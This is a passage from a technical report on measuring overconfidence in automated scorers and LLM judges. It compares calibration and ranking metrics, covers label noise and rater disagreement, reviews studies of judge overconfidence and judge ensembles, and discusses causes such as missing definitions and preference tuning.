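Error-ranking AUROC measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the audit it is 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Because it depends only on how verdicts rank by confidence, it can't detect overconfidence. Scorers E and F both have an AUROC of 0.66, though E is calibrated and F is not.

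A more practical measure is the risk-coverage curve, which shows how many errors would remain if the shop accepted only its scorer's most confident verdicts. Coverage is the share of verdicts accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. In the audit, accepting the most confident 25% gives a risk of 20%, accepting 55% gives 25%, and accepting everything gives 31.5%. The curve is fairly flat, so discarding doubtful verdicts doesn't help much. Like AUROC, the curve uses only the order of the confidence scores, so it can't show whether verdicts reported at 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. Evaluators sometimes reduce the curve to the area beneath it, but Shahnazari and colleagues point out that two models with the same area can distribute their errors very differently.

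Improving ECE can make the ranking worse. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested several training methods meant to improve the calibration of image classifiers. One of these, mixup, trains a network on blends of two images. It lowered one network's ECE from 4.1% to 3.0%, but AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.87 and the area under the risk-coverage curve rose by half. The confidence figures were closer to the network's accuracy on average but less useful for finding its errors. An audit should therefore report at least one measure of calibration and one of ranking.

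### Telling the four kinds of scorer apart

Accuracy and the overconfidence gap are enough to tell apart the four imaginary scorers from the last section, one of each kind.

| Kind | Example | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Error rate at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | A | 95% | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Accurate but uncertain | B | 90% | −30 points | 30 points | No such verdicts |
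| Confident but wrong | C | 60% | +35 points | 35 points | 40% |
| Uncertain and inaccurate | D | 60% | 0 | 0 | No such verdicts |

Neither accuracy nor ECE alone would identify a confident but wrong scorer. C and D have the same accuracy, A and D have the same ECE, and B's ECE is almost as high as C's even though B has the opposite fault.

Real scorers fit these kinds less neatly. The shop's scorer has a gap of 11 points and is wrong on 20% of its high-confidence verdicts, so it is a milder case of C. AUROC doesn't affect which kind a scorer is, but it shows whether recalibration would help staff find errors, as it would for F but not for C.

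### Three newer scores

Researchers have recently proposed several single scores meant to detect overconfidence better than ECE does. Comparing scorers C and D is an easy way to test them. D is C after recalibration and gives the same verdicts without the overconfidence, so a score that penalizes overconfidence should be better for D than for C.

| Scorer | TH-Score (higher is better) | Calibrated Size Ratio (1 is ideal) | CWSA at a cutoff of 0.5 (higher is better) |
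|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56.8 | 1 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| C | 10.5 | 8 | 0.18 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |

Only the Calibrated Size Ratio passes. The other two get worse when C loses its overconfidence, and both rank C above B even though B is right far more often.

Tian and colleagues designed the TH-Score for language-model judges. It covers only verdicts in chosen confidence bands, by default those above 90% or below 10%:

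TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage of verdicts in the bands

Accuracy here means accuracy within the bands. The score is meant to penalize overconfident errors, but it turns negative only if this accuracy falls below 50%. Above that level, a scorer can raise its score by putting more verdicts in the bands. One judge in the study was right on just 54% of its verdicts in the bands and still got a positive score. The formula also pools the two bands, so a correct verdict at 5% confidence counts as much as a correct one at 95%.

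The scores rank the study's 14 judges in almost the same order as accuracy does, so the scores add little information. They are also hard to reuse, because the published values are about half what the printed formula gives, and two of the paper's tables swap some judges' scores.

The Calibrated Size Ratio, from Martin-Maroto and colleagues, is an average over all verdicts in which a wrong verdict with confidence c counts as 1/(1 − c) and a correct one counts as zero. An error at 60% confidence counts as 2.5, and one at 95% counts as 20. A calibrated scorer should get about 1. A ratio of 8 means C's errors would be normal in a sample eight times as large.

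The proposal includes a test of whether chance could explain the ratio. If the scorer is calibrated, the standard deviation of the ratio is roughly the square root of the sum of c/(1 − c), divided by the number of verdicts. In the shop's audit, the ratio is about 2.2 and the standard deviation is 0.19, so the ratio is six standard deviations above 1.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues report near-perfect detection of overconfidence in simulations, but when most confidence figures were near 0 or 1 and the overconfidence was moderate, the ratio rose more than three standard deviations above 1 in only 30% of trials. They also tested the ratio on 15 real datasets with a classifier built from decision trees, but not on language-model judges.

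The ratio is undefined if any verdict has a confidence of 100%, which language models often report. Errors made at just below 100% confidence can make it very large. A single error at 99.9% in an audit of 200 verdicts adds 5 to the ratio. After one recalibration method pushed some confidence figures almost to 100%, the average ratio across the 15 datasets was above 300,000.

A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee calibration either. Suppose a scorer gives half its verdicts with 90% confidence and is wrong on 15% of them, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and is wrong on 20%. The ratios for the two halves are 1.5 and 0.5, which average 1, even though the scorer is overconfident in its 90% verdicts, where overconfidence matters most.

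Shahnazari and colleagues propose Confidence-Weighted Selective Accuracy (CWSA). It keeps only verdicts whose confidence c is at or above a cutoff τ and weights each by (c − τ)/(1 − τ), which rises from 0 at the cutoff to 1 at full confidence. Correct verdicts add their weight, wrong ones subtract it, and CWSA is the average of these signed weights. A variant, CWSA+, leaves out the subtraction, so it doesn't penalize errors for being confident.

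In CWSA, both the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one grow with confidence. A scorer that is right more than half the time can therefore raise its expected score by reporting higher confidence, and the expected score is highest when it reports 100% every time. This means CWSA isn't a proper scoring rule, as defined in the last section.

The proposal's own experiment supports this. With a cutoff of 0.5, a simulated "overconfident" model had a CWSA of 0.797 and a "calibrated" one 0.731, although their accuracy was almost the same. The names are also misleading, since the "overconfident" model had an ECE of 0.7% and the "calibrated" one 13%. The "calibrated" model differed in that its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but it still got the lower CWSA.

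None of the three can replace the signed gap and the error rate at high confidence. The Calibrated Size Ratio is a reasonable addition if the shop caps confidence below 100% and checks that the result doesn't depend on a single verdict.

### When the reference labels are wrong

An audit counts every disagreement with the label as an error by the scorer. Suppose the labelers get 5% of items wrong at random. A scorer that reports 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time will match only 90.5% of the labels, so its error rate will appear to be 9.5%, nearly twice the true 5%. Label mistakes make up a larger share of a scorer's apparent errors as the scorer gets better.

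If the shop knows roughly how often its labelers err, it can correct for this. With two possible verdicts and random mistakes at rate e,

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

which turns 90.5% back into 95%. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to ECE and needs only the average rate of label errors in each confidence group. In the shop's audit, a label error rate of 5% would reduce the estimated error rate at high confidence from 20% to about 17%, so faulty labels of that kind couldn't explain the overconfidence.

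Labelers' mistakes may also lean in one direction. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, allow each labeler separate error rates for positive and negative items. Suppose one labeler marks 90% of misleading replies as misleading, but also 20% of honest ones. If this labeler marks 55% of a group as misleading, the true share is (0.55 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 50%. Labeling more items wouldn't remove the bias, and a majority vote might not either. Hanada and Futami show how to estimate the error rates from several people's labels on the same items, without knowing the right answers. Their method assumes that, among items with the same true answer, people's mistakes are independent of one another and of the scorer's confidence, which is doubtful if the same replies confuse everyone.

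An easier precaution is to have someone recheck the labels on apparent confident errors. This exposed the faulty labels in the hallucination benchmark from the first section. But rechecking only the labels that disagree with the scorer can lower its measured error rate and never raise it. The shop should also recheck some labels that agree with the scorer, because the labeler and the scorer may have made the same mistake.

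### A grader that led to the wrong choice

Faulty labels can also lead an evaluator to replace confidence figures with worse ones. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) reported such a case in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. Two language models answered 300 factual questions and stated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared four rules for setting confidence: keep the stated figure, use one constant, or adjust the stated figure by either of two recalibration methods. They chose the rule with the best Brier score for each model on each of three question sets.

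The answers were first graded by exact match, which accepts an answer only if it matches one on a list. With those grades, the chosen rules beat the stated confidence by 0.239 Brier points on 141 held-out answers. With human labels for the same answers, the chosen rules were worse than the stated confidence by 0.103 points, with a 95% interval from 0.033 to 0.166.

This happened because exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers, often because they were worded differently, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. It put the models' accuracy at 48%, while people put it at 82%, so the models' confidence looked far too high. One correct answer had a stated confidence of 100%, which a recalibration rule lowered to 72%. The lower figure has a squared error of 0.52 instead of 1 if the answer is labeled wrong, and 0.08 instead of 0 if it is labeled right. Every correct answer that the grader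 rejects favors the less confident rule in this way. But a grading error doesn't affect the choice between two rules that give the answer the same confidence, so the grader's overall error rate is not enough to predict whether it will mislead.

Suppose a system accepts only answers with at least 80% confidence. If it used the chosen rules instead of the stated confidence, then for every 100 answers it would have rejected 57 more correct ones and only 8 more wrong ones.

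There is still little evidence that this happens generally. When Feng and colleagues repeated the procedure with 255 new questions, the chosen rule was worse by only 0.017 according to human labels, and the interval included zero. They also built a grader that looks up evidence when an answer matches nothing on the list. It graded new answers more accurately than eight traditional graders, but in a separate test it narrowly failed to pick the best confidence rule, as most of the others did.

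### Items on which raters split

A scorer can disagree with a label without either being wrong, because raters can reasonably split. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that recalibrating to majority labels can then make calibration worse. In a simulation where raters split 70 to 30 on one group of items, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 3.3% to 1.1% against the majority labels but raised it from 6.3% to 9.6% against individual raters' labels. The majority was always the same on the disputed items, so temperature scaling pushed confidence toward 100% when it should have been 70%.

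The shop should therefore keep the individual votes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise suggests that the target may need to be a distribution of human judgments when raters systematically disagree. A verdict of "honest" that three of five raters support counts as 0.6 correct in the reliability diagram and the overconfidence gap. If the scorer gave that verdict with 95% confidence, it was overconfident by 35 percentage points on that item.

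Tao and colleagues found that recalibrating with one randomly chosen rater's label for each item worked as well as using the full set of votes. A single vote is weak evidence about a particular reply, but across many replies the votes reproduce the split among raters. Counting confident errors takes more care, because each one is a claim that a specific verdict was wrong. The shop should count only items on which nearly all the raters reject the verdict, and report the disputed items separately.

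## How overconfident are automated scorers today?

Researchers who compared scorers' confidence with reference labels in 2025 and 2026 nearly always found overconfidence. It ranged from about 4 percentage points for one hallucination detector to around 70 for a weak judge of hard reasoning questions.

### Errors at high confidence

In the most detailed comparison, from October 2026, Liu and colleagues gave 9,852 items to five decision models and to gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. Each model had to decide whether a reply contained a particular kind of error and give a probability. In one item, a chatbot's summary of a news story gave the number of dead attackers as four instead of the story's three. Gpt-6-sol stated its probability in writing.

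Gpt-6-sol's mean confidence was 16 percentage points higher than its accuracy. It gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors.

Even so, gpt-6-sol's confident verdicts were more reliable than those of gpt-6-luna, OpenAI's decision model. Gpt-6-luna made only 47% of its errors at 90% confidence or above, but 23% of its verdicts at that level were wrong. The reported false-positive and false-negative rates imply that about 15% of gpt-6-sol's verdicts at that level were wrong. Both error rates exceed the 10% maximum for a calibrated model.

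The other four decision models were jev (TypeSafe AI), d1 (Liquid AI), clef (Cloudflare) and pplx (Perplexity). They were overconfident by only 4 to 12 points on average, and made between 10% and 30% of their errors at high confidence. Clef was one of the less accurate judges but gave high confidence to just a quarter of its verdicts, so it was closer to "uncertain and inaccurate" than to "confident but wrong".

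Liu and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-6-sol's stated confidence isn't strictly comparable with the decision models' probabilities. But gpt-6-luna returned probabilities like the other decision models and still had a gap of 18 points, so the difference in method can't fully explain the overconfidence. Some of it may come from the labels. The researchers made yes-or-no labels from the annotations in six datasets that defined errors differently, and they warn that this could have introduced mismatches.

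Confidence also clusters near the top of the scale when language models judge whether a passage answers a search query. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models with human assessors on this task. When the models gave yes-or-no verdicts, each one's average token confidence was over 95% on both its correct and its wrong verdicts. On a four-grade scale, some averages were lower, down to 87%, but they still differed little between correct and wrong verdicts. One model, Gemma, averaged 98.7% when it correctly called a passage relevant and 98.9% when it did so wrongly.

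Yu and colleagues also had the models choose the better of two passages, and showed each pair in both orders. The choice changed with the order in 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the model and the year of the test collection. In about three-quarters of those cases the model was more than 95% confident both times, so at least one of its two contradictory choices was a confident error.

Models that grade exams seem similarly overconfident. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open models decide whether students' answers in chemistry, general science and electronics met rubric items. The models were right about 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the subject and model size. Yet 86% of their confidence figures, whether stated or read from output probabilities, were above 80%.

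Suppose a school accepted some grades without a teacher's review, but wanted at most 10% of those accepted grades to be wrong. If it had chosen them by the larger models' stated confidence, it could have accepted an average of 4% of the chemistry grades, 17% of the electronics grades and 31% of the general science grades.

### The same scorer on a different task

Among the decision models that Liu and colleagues tested, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in the overconfidence gap, and the choice of model explained 15%. The average gap was 14 points when the models looked for broken instructions, 13 when they looked for contradictions within a text, and 7 when they checked a reply against a source document.

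"Confident but wrong" therefore describes how a scorer performs on a particular task. Gpt-6-luna's gap on the source-document task was 31 points, far above the average, because it wrongly flagged 70% of the sound replies. Jev missed 81% of the contradictions in one collection of reasoning chains but rarely raised a false alarm. On the instruction task it did the reverse, flagging 56% of the replies that had followed their instructions. For all five decision models, a given level of confidence implied different accuracy for different types of error.

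It is less clear which feature of a task is responsible. The source-document and instruction tasks each came from a single dataset, so the results could be due to the difficulty of the error type or to quirks of the dataset.

Changing the mix of cases can also make a calibrated scorer overconfident. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this, although it didn't measure confidence. In the study, 14 language models judged feedback that chatbots had written on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had labeled the feedback from six of the chatbots. Most of the judges approved over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

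This weakness is hard to see in overall accuracy, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that approves 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback is right on 91% of items, slightly below the 92.5% it would get by approving everything.

Suppose such a judge reports 94% confidence whenever it approves something. It is well calibrated on this material, since about 94% of the feedback it approves is valid. Suppose a worse chatbot then produces feedback that is invalid half the time. If the judge still approves the same share of valid feedback and the same share of invalid feedback, only 56% of what it approves will be valid. It will be overconfident by 38 points on those verdicts, which an audit on the first chatbot's feedback would not have revealed.

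The relevance judges also leaned toward approval. On yes-or-no verdicts, they rated 19% to 45% of passages too high and only 2% to 11% too low. But gpt-6-sol did not show this bias when it checked replies against source documents. It missed 6% of the faulty replies and wrongly flagged 29% of the sound ones.

### How much depends on the method

A judge can appear twice as overconfident under one measure of confidence as under another. In August 2025, Tian and colleagues tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other contains a subtle mistake. They measured each judge's confidence in two ways, by asking the judge how confident it was and by repeating each question ten times.

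| Judge | Accuracy, stated confidence | Calibration error, stated confidence | Accuracy, ten repetitions | Calibration error, ten repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12 points | 85.4% | 7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18 points | 64.3% | 35 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26 points | 63.1% | 35 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39 points | 49.7% | 47 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4% | 30 points | 52.6% | 14 points |
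| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74 points | 19.4% | 69 points |

Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 64.3% of pairs. Its calibration error was 18 points when confidence was taken from what the model stated, and 35 points when it was taken from how often the model repeated the same verdict. Because the model was wrong on 35.7% of pairs, overconfidence could raise that error to at most 35.7 points. The model must therefore have given the same verdict nearly every time, including when it was wrong, while stating a more modest confidence.

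Repetition increased calibration error for nine of the 14 judges and reduced it for five. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues also got the lowest calibration errors from their graders by asking the models to state their confidence as a number, which was the cheapest method. The average error was 16.6 points for stated confidence, 22.9 for repeated answers, which cost five times as much, and 23.5 for output probabilities.

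A judge's confidence also varies with the format of the verdict. *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the output probabilities of six older judges. GPT-4o's average confidence was 42% when it rated a reply from 0 to 9, and 70% when it compared two replies and could also call a tie. The rating scale spreads the probability across more options. These figures measure only confidence, so they don't show which format produced more reliable verdicts.

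### Accuracy below 50%

Several accuracies in the table are below the 50% a judge would get by guessing at random. Tian and colleagues don't explain this. The wrong answers may have been more persuasive, since JudgeBench's pairs were designed to be difficult.

Another possible cause is the scoring rule. Suppose evaluators show each pair in both orders and count the judge as right only if it picks the correct answer both times. Guessing would then score 25%, and always choosing the answer shown first would score zero. Accuracy would understate how often a single verdict was right, so calibration error would overstate the judge's overconfidence. Since we don't know whether this rule was used, it is safer to conclude that Mistral-Nemo was badly overconfident than to rely on the exact figure of 74 points.

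### Are better judges less overconfident?

GPT-4o judged more pairs correctly than Gemini 2.5 Flash when both stated their confidence, but its Brier score was much worse, at 0.40 against 0.26. Outcome uncertainty contributed almost equally to the two scores, at 0.25 and 0.24, so most of the gap came from miscalibration minus resolution, which added 0.15 to GPT-4o's score and only 0.02 to Gemini's.

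Gemini was still poorly calibrated. Its calibration error of 30 points implies a miscalibration of at least 0.09, so its resolution, which gives a user some basis for deciding which verdicts to check, must have offset at least 0.07 of that. The accuracy ranking of the two judges is uncertain, however, because with repeated answers Gemini's accuracy rose to 52.6% while GPT-4o's stayed at 49.7%.

When the study's 14 judges were asked to state their confidence, the three most accurate were Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They also had the lowest calibration errors, at 12 to 16 points. Their lower error rates explain only part of this, because their calibration errors were also smaller relative to their error rates (52% to 62%, compared with 78% for GPT-4o).

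Model size is a weaker guide to calibration. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues conclude that scale improves accuracy more than calibration. Larger models were more accurate in all three subjects, but their calibration depended on the method used to estimate confidence. From small to large models, the average calibration error of output probabilities rose from 22.6 to 24.2 points, while that of repeated answers fell only from 24.0 to 22.1.

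The results for stated confidence don't fit their summary. Its calibration error fell by 28%, from 19.7 to 14.2 points, while the error rate fell by roughly a tenth, from about 28% to 25%. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the two sets of short answers. On the long chemistry answers, calibration error fell only from 16.2 to 15.0 points.

The hallucination judges are a clearer counterexample. Liu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty replies a judge catches and the share of sound replies it accepts. Gpt-6-sol had the highest balanced accuracy on three of the five error types and nearly matched the best judge on the other two. Yet it was more overconfident than four of the five decision models, which cost at most a tenth as much to run.

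### Combining several judges

Liu and colleagues combined the verdicts of three decision models for each error type by simple majority vote. The vote improved balanced accuracy by about one point over the best single model on two types, and did worse than that model on the other three. Combining verdicts should remove some errors if the models make different mistakes, but the weaker models sometimes outvoted the stronger one.

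A cascade worked better. The strongest model decided most items and sent those where its confidence was lowest to the second model and then, if necessary, to the third. With the best settings, the cascade beat the strongest single model by 1.9 to 3.3 points on factual contradictions, fabrications and conflicts with a source document. It also scored 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than gpt-6-sol, at 1% to 3% of the cost.

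Those settings were the best of 36 combinations on the same items used to test them, which inflates the cascade's results. The researchers therefore also picked the settings on four-fifths of the items and tested them on the remaining fifth. The cascades still beat their strongest member, by 1.6 to 2.8 points, but no longer had a clear lead over gpt-6-sol. Matching that model at such a low cost is still useful, and Li and colleagues had found that a cascade from jev to a generative judge could also match that judge at a lower cost.

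Cascades gave little or no help on the other two error types, where the models' confidence was less reliable and their mistakes overlapped more. On contradictions within a text, the best cascade passed nothing on. On broken instructions, it was seven points behind gpt-6-sol. Liu and colleagues reported the accuracy of the combined verdicts but not their calibration, so it is unclear whether a cascade is less overconfident than the models in it.

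Tian and colleagues measured both accuracy and calibration error. They gave one model, the "fuser", several judges' verdicts, confidence figures and written explanations, and asked it for a final verdict and confidence. With Qwen3 as the fuser, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 77.4% to 86.3%, and calibration error fell from 11.8 to 6.4 points. A majority vote without a fuser reached 80.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 10.8 points.

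The choice of fuser matters a great deal. Qwen3 overruled the majority 46 times and was right in 34 of those cases. GPT-4o overruled it 118 times and was right in only 6. As a result, its accuracy was 49.7%, the same as when it worked alone, and its calibration was worse. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the best judges but lost eight points of accuracy as a fuser. Mistral-Nemo gained 47 points as a fuser, but its accuracy of 67% was still well below that of the majority vote.

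Only four of the 12 fusers were more accurate than the majority vote, and the same four were better calibrated. Pooling accounts for a good part of the gain, and adding an untested fuser may lose that gain. The fusers were also compared on the same 350 pairs, so Qwen3's lead could shrink on new pairs.

Voting fails when the judges make the same mistakes. In the study of programming feedback, a majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then rejected any item that at least four judges had rejected, which caught 31% of the invalid feedback and still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback. They needed human labels to find that four was the best number. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught it.

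Jain and colleagues got better results when they stopped trying to correct individual verdicts. If a share g of a chatbot's feedback is valid, the share that a judge approves should be

share approved = g × (approval rate for valid feedback) + (1 − g) × (approval rate for invalid feedback)

They used feedback with human labels to estimate each judge's two approval rates, then solved for g across all the judges at once. With labels for five chatbots, the estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 percentage points on average. The best voting rule had a maximum error of 2.8 points. A developer can use this method to estimate how good a chatbot is overall, but not to identify which pieces of feedback are wrong. The method also assumes that each judge's approval rates are the same for every chatbot, which may not hold if a new chatbot makes subtler mistakes.

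### Models that answer questions themselves

Models can also be overconfident in tasks other than judging. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave flagship models from six companies 41 questions about a fictional collection of financial documents, and ran each question three times. The models had to search the files, answer, and state their confidence from 0 to 100. When irrelevant documents surrounded the useful ones, the models gave 167 wrong answers with a usable confidence figure. Of these, 120 (72%) had a confidence of 80 or above, and only 15 had a confidence below 50.

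The 72% figure depends on how Sánchez graded the answers. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, the same fault that distorted the confidence rules in the study by Feng and colleagues. The share fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading. Confident errors were common under every grading Sánchez tried, but their exact share is uncertain.

Overconfidence also varied by model. With irrelevant documents present, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or above. Those answers averaged 98% confidence but were right 81% of the time, a gap of 17 points. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely. Its answers at 90% or above averaged 93.5% confidence and were right 89% of the time, a gap of less than five points.

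GPT-5.6-sol's gap is close to the 16 points that Liu and colleagues measured for gpt-6-sol as a judge. The models and tasks differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it gives no reason to assume that a model is better calibrated when it grades answers than when it writes them.

### Reward models and judges of character

None of these studies measured the calibration of reward models or of judges of character traits such as honesty or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so their figures are weak evidence about those scorers.

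In the sense used here, a reward model can be overconfident about which of two replies a person will prefer, but not in its score for a single reply. Developers often train reward models so that σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two replies' scores, estimates the probability that a person will prefer the first reply. A difference of 3 then corresponds to 95% confidence. An evaluator can measure overconfidence in the same way as for a judge, by checking whether people prefer the higher-scoring reply in about 95% of such pairs.

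How far the hallucination results apply to honesty depends on the kind of dishonesty. The false refund reply contradicts the shop's records, so judging it resembles checking a reply against a source document. On that task, pplx and gpt-6-sol both had a balanced accuracy of about 83%, but pplx missed 31% of the faulty replies and gpt-6-sol missed 6%. A shop worried about false reassurances would prefer gpt-6-sol, despite its greater overconfidence and many false alarms.

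The reply that praises the expensive phone plan contains no false statement, so a hallucination detector could correctly clear it with high confidence. That confidence would apply to the reply's factual accuracy and would not indicate whether customers find it misleading.

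## What makes a scorer confident where it is wrong?

A scorer can become overconfident because its accuracy falls or because its confidence rises. Missing information and unfamiliar material lower a model's accuracy without lowering its confidence to match. Some kinds of training and some ways of asking for a verdict raise confidence more than accuracy. Most of the experiments used models that answer questions or sort images, so applying the results to judges takes some inference.

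### Missing information

Suppose another customer's record at the shop reads "refund released Monday". In the shop's manual, "released" means that a manager has approved the refund and the money will leave a week later, but the scorer is given only the record. It would probably pass a reply saying that the money has been sent, and nothing in the record would lower its confidence.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, studied errors of this kind. In one of their examples, a contract defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached list, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra was asked whether this covers a similar name that isn't on the list. It answered wrongly when given only the reporting clause and correctly when also given the definition. Systems that look up passages for a model often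 leave the definition out. In tests on contracts, only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets included it.

For a controlled test, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 761 multiple-choice questions about the terms without seeing their definitions, then answered each one ten more times with its randomness turned up. Its first answer was wrong on 229 questions. On 93 of these (41%), all ten later answers repeated the mistake, so a confidence score based on how often the answers agree would be 100%. A majority vote gave the wrong answer on 62% of the 229.

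| Type of word | Error rate | Errors repeated in all ten samples | Error-ranking AUROC, agreement | Error-ranking AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar word, new meaning | 44% | 74 of 168 (44%) | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Invented word | 25% | 12 of 40 (30%) | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Familiar word, usual meaning | 15% | 7 of 21 (33%) | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The error rates and AUROCs come from a subset of 456 questions. On the full set, the error rate for redefined words was lower, at 36%, but still the highest of the three.

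Rarity can't explain these results, because the invented words were rarer than the redefined ones and caused fewer errors. More likely, an unknown word gives the model some reason for doubt that a familiar word doesn't. For redefined words, neither agreement nor stated confidence ranked errors clearly better than chance. GPT-6-astra's error rates followed the same order (37%, 13% and 4%), and the two models often missed the same questions, which limits how well disagreement between models can warn of errors. But a third of the few errors on ordinary words were also stable, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that missing definitions cause errors than that they make each error more stable.

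Supplying the source definition raised accuracy on the 761 questions from 70% to 97%, correcting 209 answers and making six correct ones wrong. When the model wrote its own explanation of the term instead, accuracy reached only 71%, with 86 answers corrected and 79 made wrong. The model therefore needed information that only the source contained, not just more text about the term.

This is strong evidence about accuracy because only the definition changed and the questions stayed the same. The evidence about confidence is weaker, partly because Wu and Xiao report how well confidence separates errors from correct answers, not how far it exceeds accuracy. Giving the decision model jev a definition raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.82, but it also changed which questions jev got wrong, so the comparison doesn't isolate an effect on confidence.

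Errors on real contracts were harder to fix. Definitions raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 79% to 84%, but about half the original errors remained. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, and some questions were faulty. A model had drafted the answer keys. One of the researchers checked 27 questions, most of them chosen because two models had disagreed about them, and found that 14 were invalid or unsupported by the source. Removing those 14 left the count of stable errors at 93 of 229, but most of the other keys remain unchecked.

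### Fitting to labels

An early explanation for overconfidence was that training labels are "hard", meaning that they record one answer as certain. Once a network has memorized its training examples, it can reduce its loss further only by raising its confidence. Raising confidence in a correct training answer from 95% to 99.9% cuts the log loss from 0.05 to 0.001, but accuracy on new cases may barely change. This fits the 2017 training run by Guo and colleagues, in which accuracy improved slightly while log loss on new images got worse.

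Hard labels don't make a model overconfident when it can't memorize them. If 60 of 100 indistinguishable replies are labeled "honest", log loss is lowest when the model gives each reply a 60% chance of being honest. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar argument to explain why base models, which have learned only to predict text, can be well calibrated. If a model were 70% confident on questions it got right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would reduce its training loss, and training tends to make such easy improvements.

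More than 650 tests measured confidence from 50 repeated answers to each question. Base models that answered directly, including small ones, were nearly always well calibrated. When the same models reasoned through mathematics problems first, they became underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but was only a weak plurality of the 50.

Two tests from 2026 also suggest that hard labels alone don't explain overconfidence. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on correct answers to seven tasks, and its average calibration error fell from 16.3 to 3.4 percentage points. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that training on labels reduced calibration error to about 4% on content moderation, which is a scoring task.

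### Preference tuning

After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer. OpenAI reported early on that this post-training can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

One common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies where people preferred one to the other. For each pair,

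loss = −ln σ(β × m)

where β is a positive constant and m is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as m grows, so training never reaches a point where it stops widening the margin. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, argue that this drives overconfidence.

That can't be the whole explanation, because log loss on a single hard label also keeps falling. Xie, Liu and Yao point to another difference: DPO fits the probability that people will prefer a reply, not the probability that an answer is right. If people like assertive replies, DPO will favor those replies whether or not they are correct.

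Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and the version trained on example replies were better calibrated than the one also trained with DPO. Huang and colleagues tested five base models and their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The post-trained versions made 10 to 35 times as many errors with at least 95% confidence. They also gave more correct answers at that confidence, so a fairer comparison is the error rate among the confident answers, which can be calculated from their counts.

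| Model | Wrong at 95% confidence or above, base | Wrong at 95% confidence or above, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.7% | 23.5% |

A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of these answers. Only the base models met that standard. The post-trained versions were also 8 to 11 points less accurate overall, but this explains little of the increase in confident errors. After post-training, Qwen3-8B made about 14% more errors in total but 35 times as many confident ones.

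Part of the increase in confident errors after post-training comes from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the plain prompts they had used for the base models, about half of the increase remained for Mistral-7B, a third for Qwen3-8B and 15% for LLaMA-3-8B. These results don't support their conclusion that changes inside the models account for most of the increase. The counts are also rough, since Qwen3-8B makes 1,768 confident errors in one of their experiments and 924 in another.

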